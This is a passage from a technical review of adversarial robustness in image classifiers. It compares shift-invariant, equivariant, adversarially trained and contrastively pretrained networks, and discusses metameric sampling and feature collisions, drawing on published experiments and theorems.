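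For a two-layer fully connected network, the nonlinear parts of these two terms cancel and leave 2z·x. The boundary is then a flat surface at right angles to x, just as for the best linear classifier without shift invariance. A two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling has a kernel that averages over all pairs of small patches from the two images. The same cancellation in each pair leaves a quantity proportional to

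(total brightness of z) × (total brightness of x)

So this network also classifies by total brightness, and on the dots its distance to the boundary is 1/√d.

The theorem assumes infinite width, two layers without bias terms, and exactly two training images, each the negative of the other. The total brightness of x must also be nonzero, or the convolutional kernel cannot separate the pair. The cancellation works only because the images are opposites, so the theorem does not extend to thousands of photographs. Infinite width does not seem essential, though. Singla and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks on the two dots and searched for the smallest successful perturbation. Its average length was close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the shift-invariant one.

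### Experiments on real images

Singla and colleagues next tested networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers. The shift-invariant ones had a single convolutional layer with circular padding, followed by global average pooling. The researchers measured invariance by shift consistency, the percentage of the time that a network's predicted label stays the same after a random shift. The fully connected networks scored between 16% and 21%, while the convolutional ones are fully invariant by design. Both kinds had similar accuracy on unperturbed images. Under ten-step PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, however, the fully connected networks were more accurate, especially when large perturbations were allowed.

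Fully connected and convolutional networks differ in many ways, so the most informative experiment varied the invariance of a single design. Each network had one layer of 1,000 filters, each 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as an MNIST image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding surrounds the image with copies of its own pixels, so the filter can slide to more positions, and the network averages over them. Shift consistency was 18% without padding, 22% with 12 pixels of padding, 38% with 20, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28. The more consistent networks were less robust in both norms. Since the number and size of the filters never changed, this is good evidence that shift invariance itself reduced robustness, at least for shallow networks on centred digits.

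The comparisons of larger networks are much less controlled. On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, ResNets (a family of deep convolutional networks) were far more accurate than fully connected networks on unperturbed images but less accurate under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, five ResNet variants had a shift consistency above 75%. AlexNet, an older convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers instead of global pooling, scored 35%, and a fully connected network with sparse weights scored 29%. These two started with lower accuracy than the ResNets but lost it more slowly as attacks grew stronger.

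On ImageNet, AlexNet was again the most robust convolutional network and had the lowest consistency, at 78% against more than 85% for the others. Singla and colleagues then compared two large ResNets with two vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters across it. The transformers were more robust and less consistent, at 78% and 84% against 87% and 88% for the ResNets.

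AlexNet, ResNets and transformers differ in depth, normalisation, activation functions and training as well as in shift invariance. Singla and colleagues ruled out batch normalisation as an explanation by showing that AlexNet was also more robust than a VGG network (another convolutional design) that did not use it. Most of the other differences remain possible explanations. A less accurate network may also lose accuracy more slowly under attack because it has learned fewer of the subtle features that attackers exploit.

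In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues controlled for more of these differences by comparing a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar size (22 and 25 million parameters) and almost identical ImageNet accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the transformer's robust accuracy was 22.1% and the ResNet's was 17.8%. Both scored 0% at the more usual budget of 4/255, so the transformer's advantage appeared only for perturbations far smaller than those defences normally have to withstand.

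After adversarial training, the transformer at first seemed more robust too, with 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 against 26.4% for the ResNet. Bai and colleagues then replaced the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU that the transformer used, and the ResNet's accuracy also reached 35.5%. The activation function therefore accounted for the entire nine-point gap. Changing it doesn't alter the architecture's shift invariance, because it acts on each value in the feature map separately.

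Data augmentation explained another gap between the transformer and the ResNet, this time against an attack that pastes up to four textured patches over as much as a tenth of the image. The transformer initially scored 47.7% and the ResNet 19.7%. Adding CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, raised the ResNet to 49.1%. Bai and colleagues did not measure shift consistency, so they did not test Singla's hypothesis directly. But activation functions and augmentation changed the results so much that comparing transformers with ResNets provides only weak evidence about invariance.

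### When the shift-invariant network was more robust

Singla and colleagues also found a case in which shift invariance helped. They created two artificial datasets of 2,000-value signals and varied n, which sets the number of signals in each class. One dataset contained random vectors at right angles to one another. The other contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation the attack found, so larger numbers mean a more robust network.

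| Signals and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

On the random vectors, the shift-invariant network was about a third as robust at n = 50. On the waves, it was about twice as robust at n = 50 and three times as robust at n = 200.

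The datasets differ in how many dimensions shifts add to each class. The shifted copies of one random vector together span all 2,000 dimensions, and the network has to fit a boundary around all those copies. A shifted sine wave, however, is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which the class already contains, so treating all its shifts alike adds no new dimensions.

The wave example also shows that the linear theorem predicts little about nonlinear networks. Every complete wave averages to zero, so all the signals have the same DC component and no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the classes. A nonlinear network can measure a frequency's strength regardless of where the wave begins, which is probably why it did so well here.

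These results leave open whether extra dimensions reduce robustness directly or only because they usually bring the classes closer together. To separate the two, Singla and colleagues built a third dataset, in which each signal combines a component of size p shared by its whole class with a random component of its own. Raising n adds dimensions, but the gap between the classes is always at least √2 × p. They trained only fully connected networks on it. With p = 0, increasing n from 50 to 200 reduced the average attack distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, the same increase reduced it only from 0.181 to 0.170, so adding dimensions had little effect once the classes had a guaranteed gap.

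This makes geometric sense because the decision boundary has to lie between the classes. If invariance adds copies of the images that lie close to the other class, as with the dots, the boundary has less room. If the copies stay well apart, as with the waves, invariance need not reduce robustness and can help the network find a feature that separates the classes widely. Singla and colleagues call this explanation tentative, since it rests on simple artificial data, and the margin between all the shifted photographs of cats and dogs is hard to compute.

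### Equivariant layers as a defence

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about built-in symmetry. They added rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant layers to small convolutional networks and reported large gains in robustness without adversarial training. The rotation layers apply each filter at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the scale layers process resized copies of the image with shared filters. In their "parallel" design, ordinary, rotation and scale branches each process the image, and the network joins their features.

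The attacks were PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler attack that takes one full-sized step in the direction of the gradient's signs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, a plain ten-layer network was 11.0% accurate under PGD and the parallel network was 64.8% accurate, according to Wang and colleagues' conference slides. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 2.5% and 29.6%.

Wang and colleagues also tested networks in which every convolutional layer was rotation-equivariant. In an appendix, they compared the ten-layer version with an adversarially trained plain network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

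| Network | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.0% | 0.1% | 18.6% |
| Rotation-equivariant, no adversarial training | 65.0% | 37.8% | 60.2% |
| Plain, adversarially trained | 67.0% | 42.1% | 57.3% |

The equivariant network was almost as accurate as an adversarially trained network under PGD, and slightly more accurate under the weaker FGSM attack at the larger perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.10, the equivariant network's accuracy under PGD fell to 12.5%.

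If these numbers are right, changing the layers gives nearly as much robustness as adversarial training with far less computation, but there are reasons to doubt them. At a budget of 0.03, close to the standard 8/255, the equivariant network scored 52.4%, slightly above the 51.0% that *Robust Alignment* reported under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained WideResNet. The adversarially trained plain network scored 54.0%, although Zhang and colleagues had measured only 47.0% for standard adversarial training under a 20-step PGD attack at almost the same budget. The attack may therefore have been fairly weak, or the budget may refer to a different pixel scale. In the paper's favour, PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, whereas defences that merely hide the gradient often lack one of these patterns. Repeating the experiments with AutoAttack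 or an adaptive attack would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so.

The gains also depended heavily on the design. A cascaded version, which applied the layers one after another, and a version that combined the three branches with learned weights had almost no robustness to PGD at the larger budgets. Wang and colleagues then attacked images that already had natural corruptions such as fog, blur or noise. At a budget of 0.01, the plain network averaged 7.3% accuracy. The parallel network with only a rotation branch reached 13.6%, but the other three designs scored between 2.8% and 3.0%. Those three included the parallel network with both rotation and scale branches, the best of the five designs on uncorrupted images. This reversal would be surprising if symmetry itself smoothed the decision boundary, as the paper argues.

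The paper's theory doesn't explain the gains either. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of an equivariant network has the same size at an image and at its rotated copies, but it could be large at all of them. In *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) point out that if a network is exactly invariant to a rotation that only rearranges pixels, any perturbation that fools it on an image will, once rotated, fool it on the rotated image too. Symmetry therefore makes the network equally vulnerable on both images, but doesn't necessarily make it less vulnerable. They also found that rotation-equivariant networks, like ordinary ones, became less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations when trained on wider ranges of rotation.

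It is also unclear how much symmetry these networks have. The parallel design keeps an ordinary branch, so the whole network is not rotation-equivariant. Even networks built entirely from equivariant layers can lose exact equivariance when they shrink their feature maps. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) reports that changing the input's width by one pixel can cause this. Unlike invariant features, equivariant features still record an object's orientation, so a robustness gain from equivariant layers would not contradict a loss from pooling away position.

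An earlier test found no comparable benefit against pixel perturbations. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared three kinds of rotation-equivariant network with ordinary networks of the same size. FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, fooled nearly all of them completely. DeepFool has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so its success rate might not reflect differences in the size of perturbation each network required, but they found no significant added robustness under FGSM either.

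Equivariance helped more against the transformations it was designed for. In tests by Dumont and colleagues on CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10 degrees fooled an ordinary ResNet 77.9% of the time and its equivariant counterpart 52.1% of the time. Shifts of up to three pixels fooled the ordinary network 88.8% of the time and the equivariant one 66.5% of the time. But on MNIST, rotations fooled one of the equivariant designs, the Harmonic Network, more often than the ordinary network (4.8% versus 1.2% of the time).

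## Does training on rotated and shifted images cost adversarial robustness?

Training on rotated and shifted images usually reduces robustness to small pixel perturbations, but the amount varies a lot. When researchers added rotations to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by 10 to 17 points in some experiments and by only 2 in another. The loss seems to depend on the range of rotation angles and on how the training combines rotations with pixel perturbations.

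### Experiments in both directions

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath and colleagues drew two curves for each network. The invariance profile plots the rate of invariance (how often the predicted label stays the same) for random rotations of up to θ degrees, as θ grows from 0 to 180. The robustness profile plots

1 − fooling rate = share of test images with f(x + δ) = f(x)

as the budget ε grows, where δ is the perturbation that a PGD attack finds. Neither curve uses the correct labels, but according to their *Supplementary Material*, accuracy shows the same trends. They preferred the label-free measures because every curve then starts at 100%, which makes networks easier to compare.

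They first trained networks without adversarial training on randomly rotated images, with the maximum angle ranging from 30 to 180 degrees in steps of 30, and then did the same with shifts. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, VGG16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, each in an ordinary and a rotation-equivariant version. As the range of training rotations grew, the networks became more invariant to rotation and less robust to PGD. The equivariant networks lost robustness too. On MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 fell from about 65% without rotations to 20% with rotations of up to 180 degrees. The average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that DeepFool needed fell from about 5 to below 4, so the decision boundary had moved closer to the test images.

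These numbers probably come from weaker attacks than the budget suggests. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports 0% for a standard MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Kamath and colleagues normalised their images first, so the same budget may allow a smaller change in brightness. On CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255, a network without adversarial training has almost no robustness to lose. VGG16 scored 0.05% when trained without rotations and 0.00% when trained with them.

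Adversarially trained networks provide a better test. The table compares such networks trained with and without random rotations of up to 180 degrees. The PGD budget is 8/255.

| Network and training | Original images | Randomly rotated images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, PGD | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| The same with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.7% | 33.5% | 47.7% |
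| The same with rotations | 65.3% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.8% | 33.0% | 50.9% |
| The same with rotations | 68.2% | 68.2% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.3% | 19.4% | 23.3% |
| The same with rotations | 41.5% | 41.4% | 16.0% |

Rotations lowered accuracy under attack in every case, but they also lowered accuracy on the original images by 14 to 25 points. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack rose from 56% to 60% for VGG16 and from 57% to 58% for ResNet-18. Those networks lost robust accuracy because they had become worse at recognising images in general. With TRADES, the share fell from 62% to 53%, so the rotations also made correct predictions more vulnerable to attack.

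Training in two stages didn't help. When VGG16 was trained for adversarial robustness first and on rotated images second, its accuracy under PGD attack dropped to zero. In the opposite order, its accuracy on rotated images dropped back to 33.2%. A curriculum that gradually increased the difficulty of both the attacks and the rotations gave a better balance.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training reduces invariance to rotations and shifts. They adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the rate of invariance fell as the perturbation budget grew. The evidence for this half of the trade-off is weaker, though, because accuracy on rotated images hardly changed. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it was 34.0% after standard training and 33.1% after adversarial training. Neither network was trained on large rotations, so both classified them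 poorly.

Engstrom and colleagues, who let an attacker choose the worst rotation or shift, had earlier described the two kinds of robustness as "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Their MNIST results are an exception, because adversarial training made the network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts combined. Nearly all of the added vulnerability was to shifts. Worst-case accuracy fell from 89.8% to 34.1% under shifts of up to three pixels, but went from 71.0% to 72.0% under rotations of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered both worst-case accuracies by a few points, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points.

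Adversarial training can improve robustness to local warping even as it reduces robustness to rotations and shifts. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 with increasing numbers of PGD steps. With more steps, the networks became less robust to transformations of the whole image, such as rotations and shifts, but more robust to attacks that move individual pixels slightly. Sun and colleagues suggest an explanation based on maps of which pixels influence the output. In PGD-trained networks, the influential pixels were concentrated along the outlines of objects, while in networks trained on rotations and shifts they were spread over more of the image. Such maps are only suggestive evidence for the explanation.

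### The theorem and its limits

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The weak features are

xₜ = 2cₜy/√d + noise, for t from 1 to d

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each cₜ is a fixed sign, +1 or −1. If d is 10,000, the informative part of each weak feature is only 0.02. But multiplying every weak feature by its sign and adding them all up gives a total that lies, on average, two standard deviations from zero, on the side of the correct label. The total alone therefore predicts the label about 97.7% of the time.

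With an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 4/√d, here 0.04, an attacker can move every weak feature from its typical value for one class to its typical value for the other. The attacker cannot change the strong feature's sign, because that takes a perturbation of at least 1. A "rotation" in this task shifts the weak features cyclically and leaves x₀ in place, as a quarter turn does with the centre pixel of an image. Kamath and colleagues take the signs cₜ from an error-correcting code, so the rotated pattern differs from the original in at least three eighths of its positions. As a result, the best classifier for unrotated inputs has an accuracy of at least 97% on those inputs but at most 85% on rotated ones.

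Spatial accuracy here means accuracy on randomly rotated inputs. Theorem 2 amounts to

adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × spatial accuracy

The proof relies on inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart. After the attack, the weak features of a positive input look exactly like those of a negative one. If the strong feature is also −1, the whole input looks like an ordinary negative input, so a classifier that labels the ordinary input correctly must mislabel the attacked one. The factor (1 − p)/p reflects how often such matches occur, and the same argument works for every rotation.

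With p = 0.8, the factor is one quarter. A model with 90% adversarial accuracy could then have at most 40% spatial accuracy, and a model with 90% spatial accuracy could have at most 77.5% adversarial accuracy.

The case with the 40% cap can't occur. The same inequality holds for accuracy on unrotated inputs, which is never lower than adversarial accuracy, so adversarial accuracy can't exceed 80% when p = 0.8. A classifier that looks only at x₀ reaches this limit. It is also 80% accurate on rotated inputs, and its predictions never change under rotation because rotation doesn't affect x₀. The most robust classifier in this task is therefore perfectly invariant. The theorem describes a conflict between robustness and accuracy on rotated inputs, not between robustness and invariance. Raising spatial accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers adversarial accuracy by at least 2.5 points.

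The theorem also assumes that the only evidence the attacker can't remove is unreliable. If p were 0.99, spatial accuracy of 90% would still allow adversarial accuracy of 99.1%. People easily recognise photographs after a typical ℓ∞ attack, so real images probably contain reliable evidence that small perturbations can't remove. Tramèr and Boneh, who use a similar task, warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They suspect instead that current networks learn superficial statistics that resemble these weak features.

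If so, removing a fragile feature should help. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) gives a small example. Removing one fragile feature from a rotation-equivariant classifier made it more robust to attacks developed on several other models and preserved ordinary accuracy better than adversarial training did.

### Training against several kinds of perturbation

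In Tramèr and Boneh's own theorem, the conflict is more direct because the rotation or shift moves the strong feature. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction can put it in any of 49 positions, hidden among the weak features. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists pixel perturbations, but a shift can hide the feature from it. If it instead ignores all 49 positions, it resists shifts but has only the weak features left, which tiny pixel changes can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2, the error of always guessing the same class, minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions grows.

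Real networks did much better than that. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image with both pixel perturbations and rotations or shifts, then trained on whichever attack raised the loss more. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a network trained only against pixel perturbations was 71.0% accurate under them. The jointly trained network was 65.7% accurate when the attacker could choose either kind of attack for each image, compared with the 71.0% it could have reached without a trade-off. On MNIST, the jointly trained network was 83.8% accurate and could have reached 91.4% without a trade-off.

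At least part of this loss is avoidable on the same data. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on its training set, so it could fit both attacks but didn't generalise. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black areas at the edges. A system could detect these areas and send those images to a network trained on rotations, and all other images to one trained on pixel perturbations. That would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, but joint training didn't produce this solution.

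An attacker can also combine rotations and shifts with pixel perturbations. When Tramèr and Boneh combined weaker versions of both, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) went further and applied both kinds of perturbation at full strength. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, changing only the perturbations in the consistency penalty. The pixel attack in the table is Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong automated attack.

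| Perturbations in training | Original images | Pixel attack | Worst rotation and shift | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel only | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| Rotation and shift only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Whichever is worse for each image | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 14.3% |
| Both together on every image | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 19.4% |
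| Random choice of pixel, spatial or both | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% |

Training on the worse of the two perturbations reduced robustness to pixel attacks by only 2.3 points and raised worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts by 59 points. Applying both perturbations to every training image lowered robustness to pixel attacks by 13 points. This is close to the 12 points that VGG16 lost in Kamath and colleagues' experiment, where training images were also rotated and then attacked. Much of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from combining both perturbations in every training image. However, Kamath and colleagues also used much wider rotations, which could explain their larger losses, and these experiments do not separate the two explanations.

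Even the best network's robustness to both perturbations together is only 35.3%. The true figure may be lower, because Rowe and colleagues chose the worst rotation first and then searched for a pixel perturbation, so they could have missed more damaging combinations.

Robustness to one type of pixel perturbation can also conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, where ℓ1 is the sum of all the pixel changes. The networks seemed to resist all three, but their accuracy was only about 50% against attacks that don't use gradients. Their first layer had learned to ignore any pixel below a brightness threshold. This invariance protected them from ℓ∞ attacks, because most MNIST pixels are black and a small ℓ∞ perturbation of those pixels had no effect. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can concentrate its whole perturbation on a few pixels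 and push them past the threshold. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward brightening those pixels, which hid the networks' weakness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining teaches a network to ignore augmentations such as cropping and colour changes, without using labels. For each image x, the method creates an augmented copy x⁺ and minimises

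−log [ s(x, x⁺) / ( s(x, x⁺) + Σ s(x, xᵢ⁻) ) ]

where s measures how similar the features of two images are, and the xᵢ⁻ are other images in the same batch. The loss falls when the features of x and its copy move closer together, and when the features of different images move apart.

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 using different methods but nearly the same augmentations. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the contrastive network was 13.7% accurate and an ordinary supervised network was 18.6% accurate. Supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to bring the representations of same-class images closer together, reached 24.3%. They also compared publicly available ImageNet networks under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.25/255.

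| Network | Pretraining | Spreads different images apart? | Original images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | By class only | 76.7% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | Yes | 69.0% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | Yes | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | No | 74.6% | 17.3% |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | By class only | 81.1% | 47.0% |
| Vision transformer | MoCo v3 | Yes | 76.7% | 27.9% |
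| Vision transformer | DINO | No | 78.0% | 51.5% |

All five label-free methods train the network to give similar features to different versions of an image. If this invariance caused the vulnerability, BYOL and DINO should be vulnerable too, but at this budget they were slightly more robust than the supervised networks. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, DINO fell behind the supervised transformer, scoring 14.1% against 27.5%. BYOL stayed slightly ahead of its supervised counterpart, though both scored below 2%.

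Gupta and colleagues instead blame "false negatives", pairs of different images that belong to the same class. Without labels, the contrastive loss pushes two photographs of cats apart just as it does a cat and a truck. Each class then spreads out, and more of its images lie near a boundary. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class after supervised contrastive training, but only 1.19 times after label-free training. When the researchers stopped the loss from separating images with very similar features, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap with the supervised contrastive network.

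The differences matter only for very weak attacks. At the standard budget of 8/255, the supervised and contrastive CIFAR-10 networks both had 0% accuracy. Adding adversarial training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget to about 40%, and removing likely false negatives raised it by another one to two percentage points.

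## How much can an image change without changing a network's output?

An image can change from one object into another while a network's output stays the same. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues made images that showed different things but received identical scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network must be wrong about at least one of these images, but invariance isn't necessarily the cause, because many of them are also sensitivity adversarial examples. Later experiments showed that adversarial training makes it harder to match a network's hidden features across different-looking images, even though it also makes the predicted label harder to change.

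### Pre-images

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. Jacobsen and colleagues define pre-images at several levels. An image's pre-image at a hidden layer contains every input with the same activations there. Its logit pre-image contains every input with the same score for every class, and its argmax pre-image every input with the same top class. Later layers can't recover information that earlier layers discard, so the sets grow from the hidden layers to the label.

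A classifier has to give some outputs to many different images, since every photograph of a cat should get the label "cat". Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count the independent directions in which an input can move without changing the features. If the input has d values, and the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input has rank r, there are d − r such directions, at least for very small movements. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If the network has 1,000 logits, r is at most 1,000, so at least 149,528 directions leave every logit unchanged. The count doesn't measure whether moving in those directions changes anything people care about.

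### An invertible network

In an ordinary network, finding other inputs that give the same output takes a long search. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided the search by building the fully invertible RevNet, a classifier that can run backwards. A typical invertible layer splits its input into two halves, keeps the first half and adds some function of it to the second. To undo the layer, one recomputes the function from the unchanged first half and subtracts it from the second.

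The final code of this network has as many numbers as the input, and no two inputs share a code. The classifier uses one number per class as the logits and doesn't use the rest, which leaves 774 unused variables for a 784-pixel digit and ten classes. On ImageNet, the network's error was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19 and the 30.4% of ResNet-18, so poor accuracy alone doesn't explain its faults.

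The attack, metameric sampling, takes two images, A and B. It runs both through the network, combines the class variables of A with the unused variables of B, and runs the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(class variables of A, unused variables of B)

The resulting image, x*, has exactly the same logits as A. If the class variables captured everything that makes A an image of a cat, x* should also show a cat, perhaps in the pose or lighting of B.

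Jacobsen and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 10, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on. The network classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly, yet the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

They explain how this can happen with a simpler classifier that ignores the last coordinate and labels a point "outer" if the other 99 have a combined length above 5.5. On a random point of the outer sphere, the last coordinate is usually around 1 in size, so the others have a length of about 9.95. The classifier errs only if the last coordinate exceeds about 8.35 in size, which practically never happens by chance, so its test accuracy is perfect. But an attacker can raise an inner point's last coordinate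 to about 9.95, which moves the point onto the outer sphere. The classifier still computes a length of about 1 and labels the point "inner".

On MNIST, metameric sampling could turn almost any digit into any other while all ten logits stayed fixed. On ImageNet, the sampled images looked fairly natural, apart from some coloured artefacts, and showed the content of image B but kept all 1,000 scores of image A. The unused variables clearly held information about the class, since a separate classifier trained on them alone misclassified 0.34% of MNIST test digits, slightly fewer than the network's 0.39%.

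Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard cross-entropy loss. Once a few features predict the training labels, minimizing this loss doesn't require the network to use the others. They propose an extra loss that removes class information from the unused variables.

They also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152, which isn't invertible. Starting from one image, they adjusted the pixels over 3,000 gradient steps to minimise the mean squared difference between its 1,000 logits and those of another image. The logits matched only approximately, but the same mismatch between logits and visible content appeared, so the mismatch doesn't depend on invertible layers.

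### One image, two starting points

Imagine an image that looks like a terrier but that the network labels "goose". Compared with a photograph of a goose, the content has changed and the prediction hasn't, so it is an invariance adversarial example. Compared with a photograph of a terrier, the prediction has changed and the content hasn't, so it is a sensitivity adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues write the two descriptions as

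x* = x₁ + Δ₁, with f(x*) ≠ f(x₁) and O(x*) = O(x₁)

x* = x₂ + Δ₂, with f(x*) = f(x₂) and O(x*) ≠ O(x₂)

where x₁ is the terrier and x₂ the goose. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ can be any size, nearly every misclassified image fits both descriptions.

This limits what we can conclude from the unbounded attacks. The ResNet-152 attack starts from an image of a terrier and changes pixels until the logits match those of a goose. If the changes are faint, this is a targeted sensitivity attack with an unusually demanding target. The result could mean that the network was insensitive to the terrier or that it responded too strongly to a faint pattern. Distinguishing these two faults requires a limit on the size of the change.

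The simple sphere classifier is a clearer case of excessive invariance because it ignores a coordinate that can determine the correct answer. It isn't fragile in the usual sense, since an attacker has to reduce the norm of the first 99 coordinates from 9.95 to 5.5 to flip its prediction on a typical outer point, a change of nearly half the sphere's radius.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found evidence of invariance in real networks that extends beyond single misclassified images. Their algorithm starts from a photograph of a goose and moves it toward one of a terrier. At each step, it removes the part of the movement along the gradient of the loss, since only that part changes the network's confidence to first order. It then adds a small correction to restore any lost confidence.

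For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square average of 0.008, about two brightness steps out of 255. Each looks like a terrier with faint noise, but the network's confidence in the original class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the starting photograph to the final image. The region that the network labels "goose" therefore extends unbroken almost to the terrier photograph. A standard targeted attack also produces a terrier labelled "goose", but confidence in that label falls almost to zero partway along the line between it and a real goose.

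The logits of a real photograph contain more information about its appearance than metameric samples might suggest. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their logits alone. The reconstructions kept most colours, textures and backgrounds, but lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects.

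The two findings are compatible because logits and unused variables vary together in real photographs. A generator can learn this relationship and use it to fill in the missing detail, while metameric sampling breaks it by design. Jacobsen and colleagues note that their samples would follow the natural distribution of images only if the two groups of variables were independent.

### Feature collisions after adversarial training

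Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked one step before the logits, at the activations R(x) of the last hidden layer. They took a starting image x₁ and a target x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

The search altered a starting image to match the features of a target image. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result had nearly the same features as the target but still looked like the starting image. Two images that look different but have nearly the same features are called a feature collision. With a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the result looked like the target, so matching the target's features meant reproducing much of what a person would see in it.

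They then capped the length of δ. Under a small cap, the ordinary network's features still came close to the target's, but the robust network's features did so only when the cap was much larger than the limit used in its training. The robust features also produced recognisable reconstructions of objects from classes not in the training data. Adversarial training had therefore changed how the features responded to perturbations much larger than those it used.

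Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues hired online workers to judge them instead. The researchers altered random noise to match a target image's features, then asked the workers whether the result looked more like the target or the original noise. The table gives the share of answers that chose the target.

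| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.0% | 95.5% |
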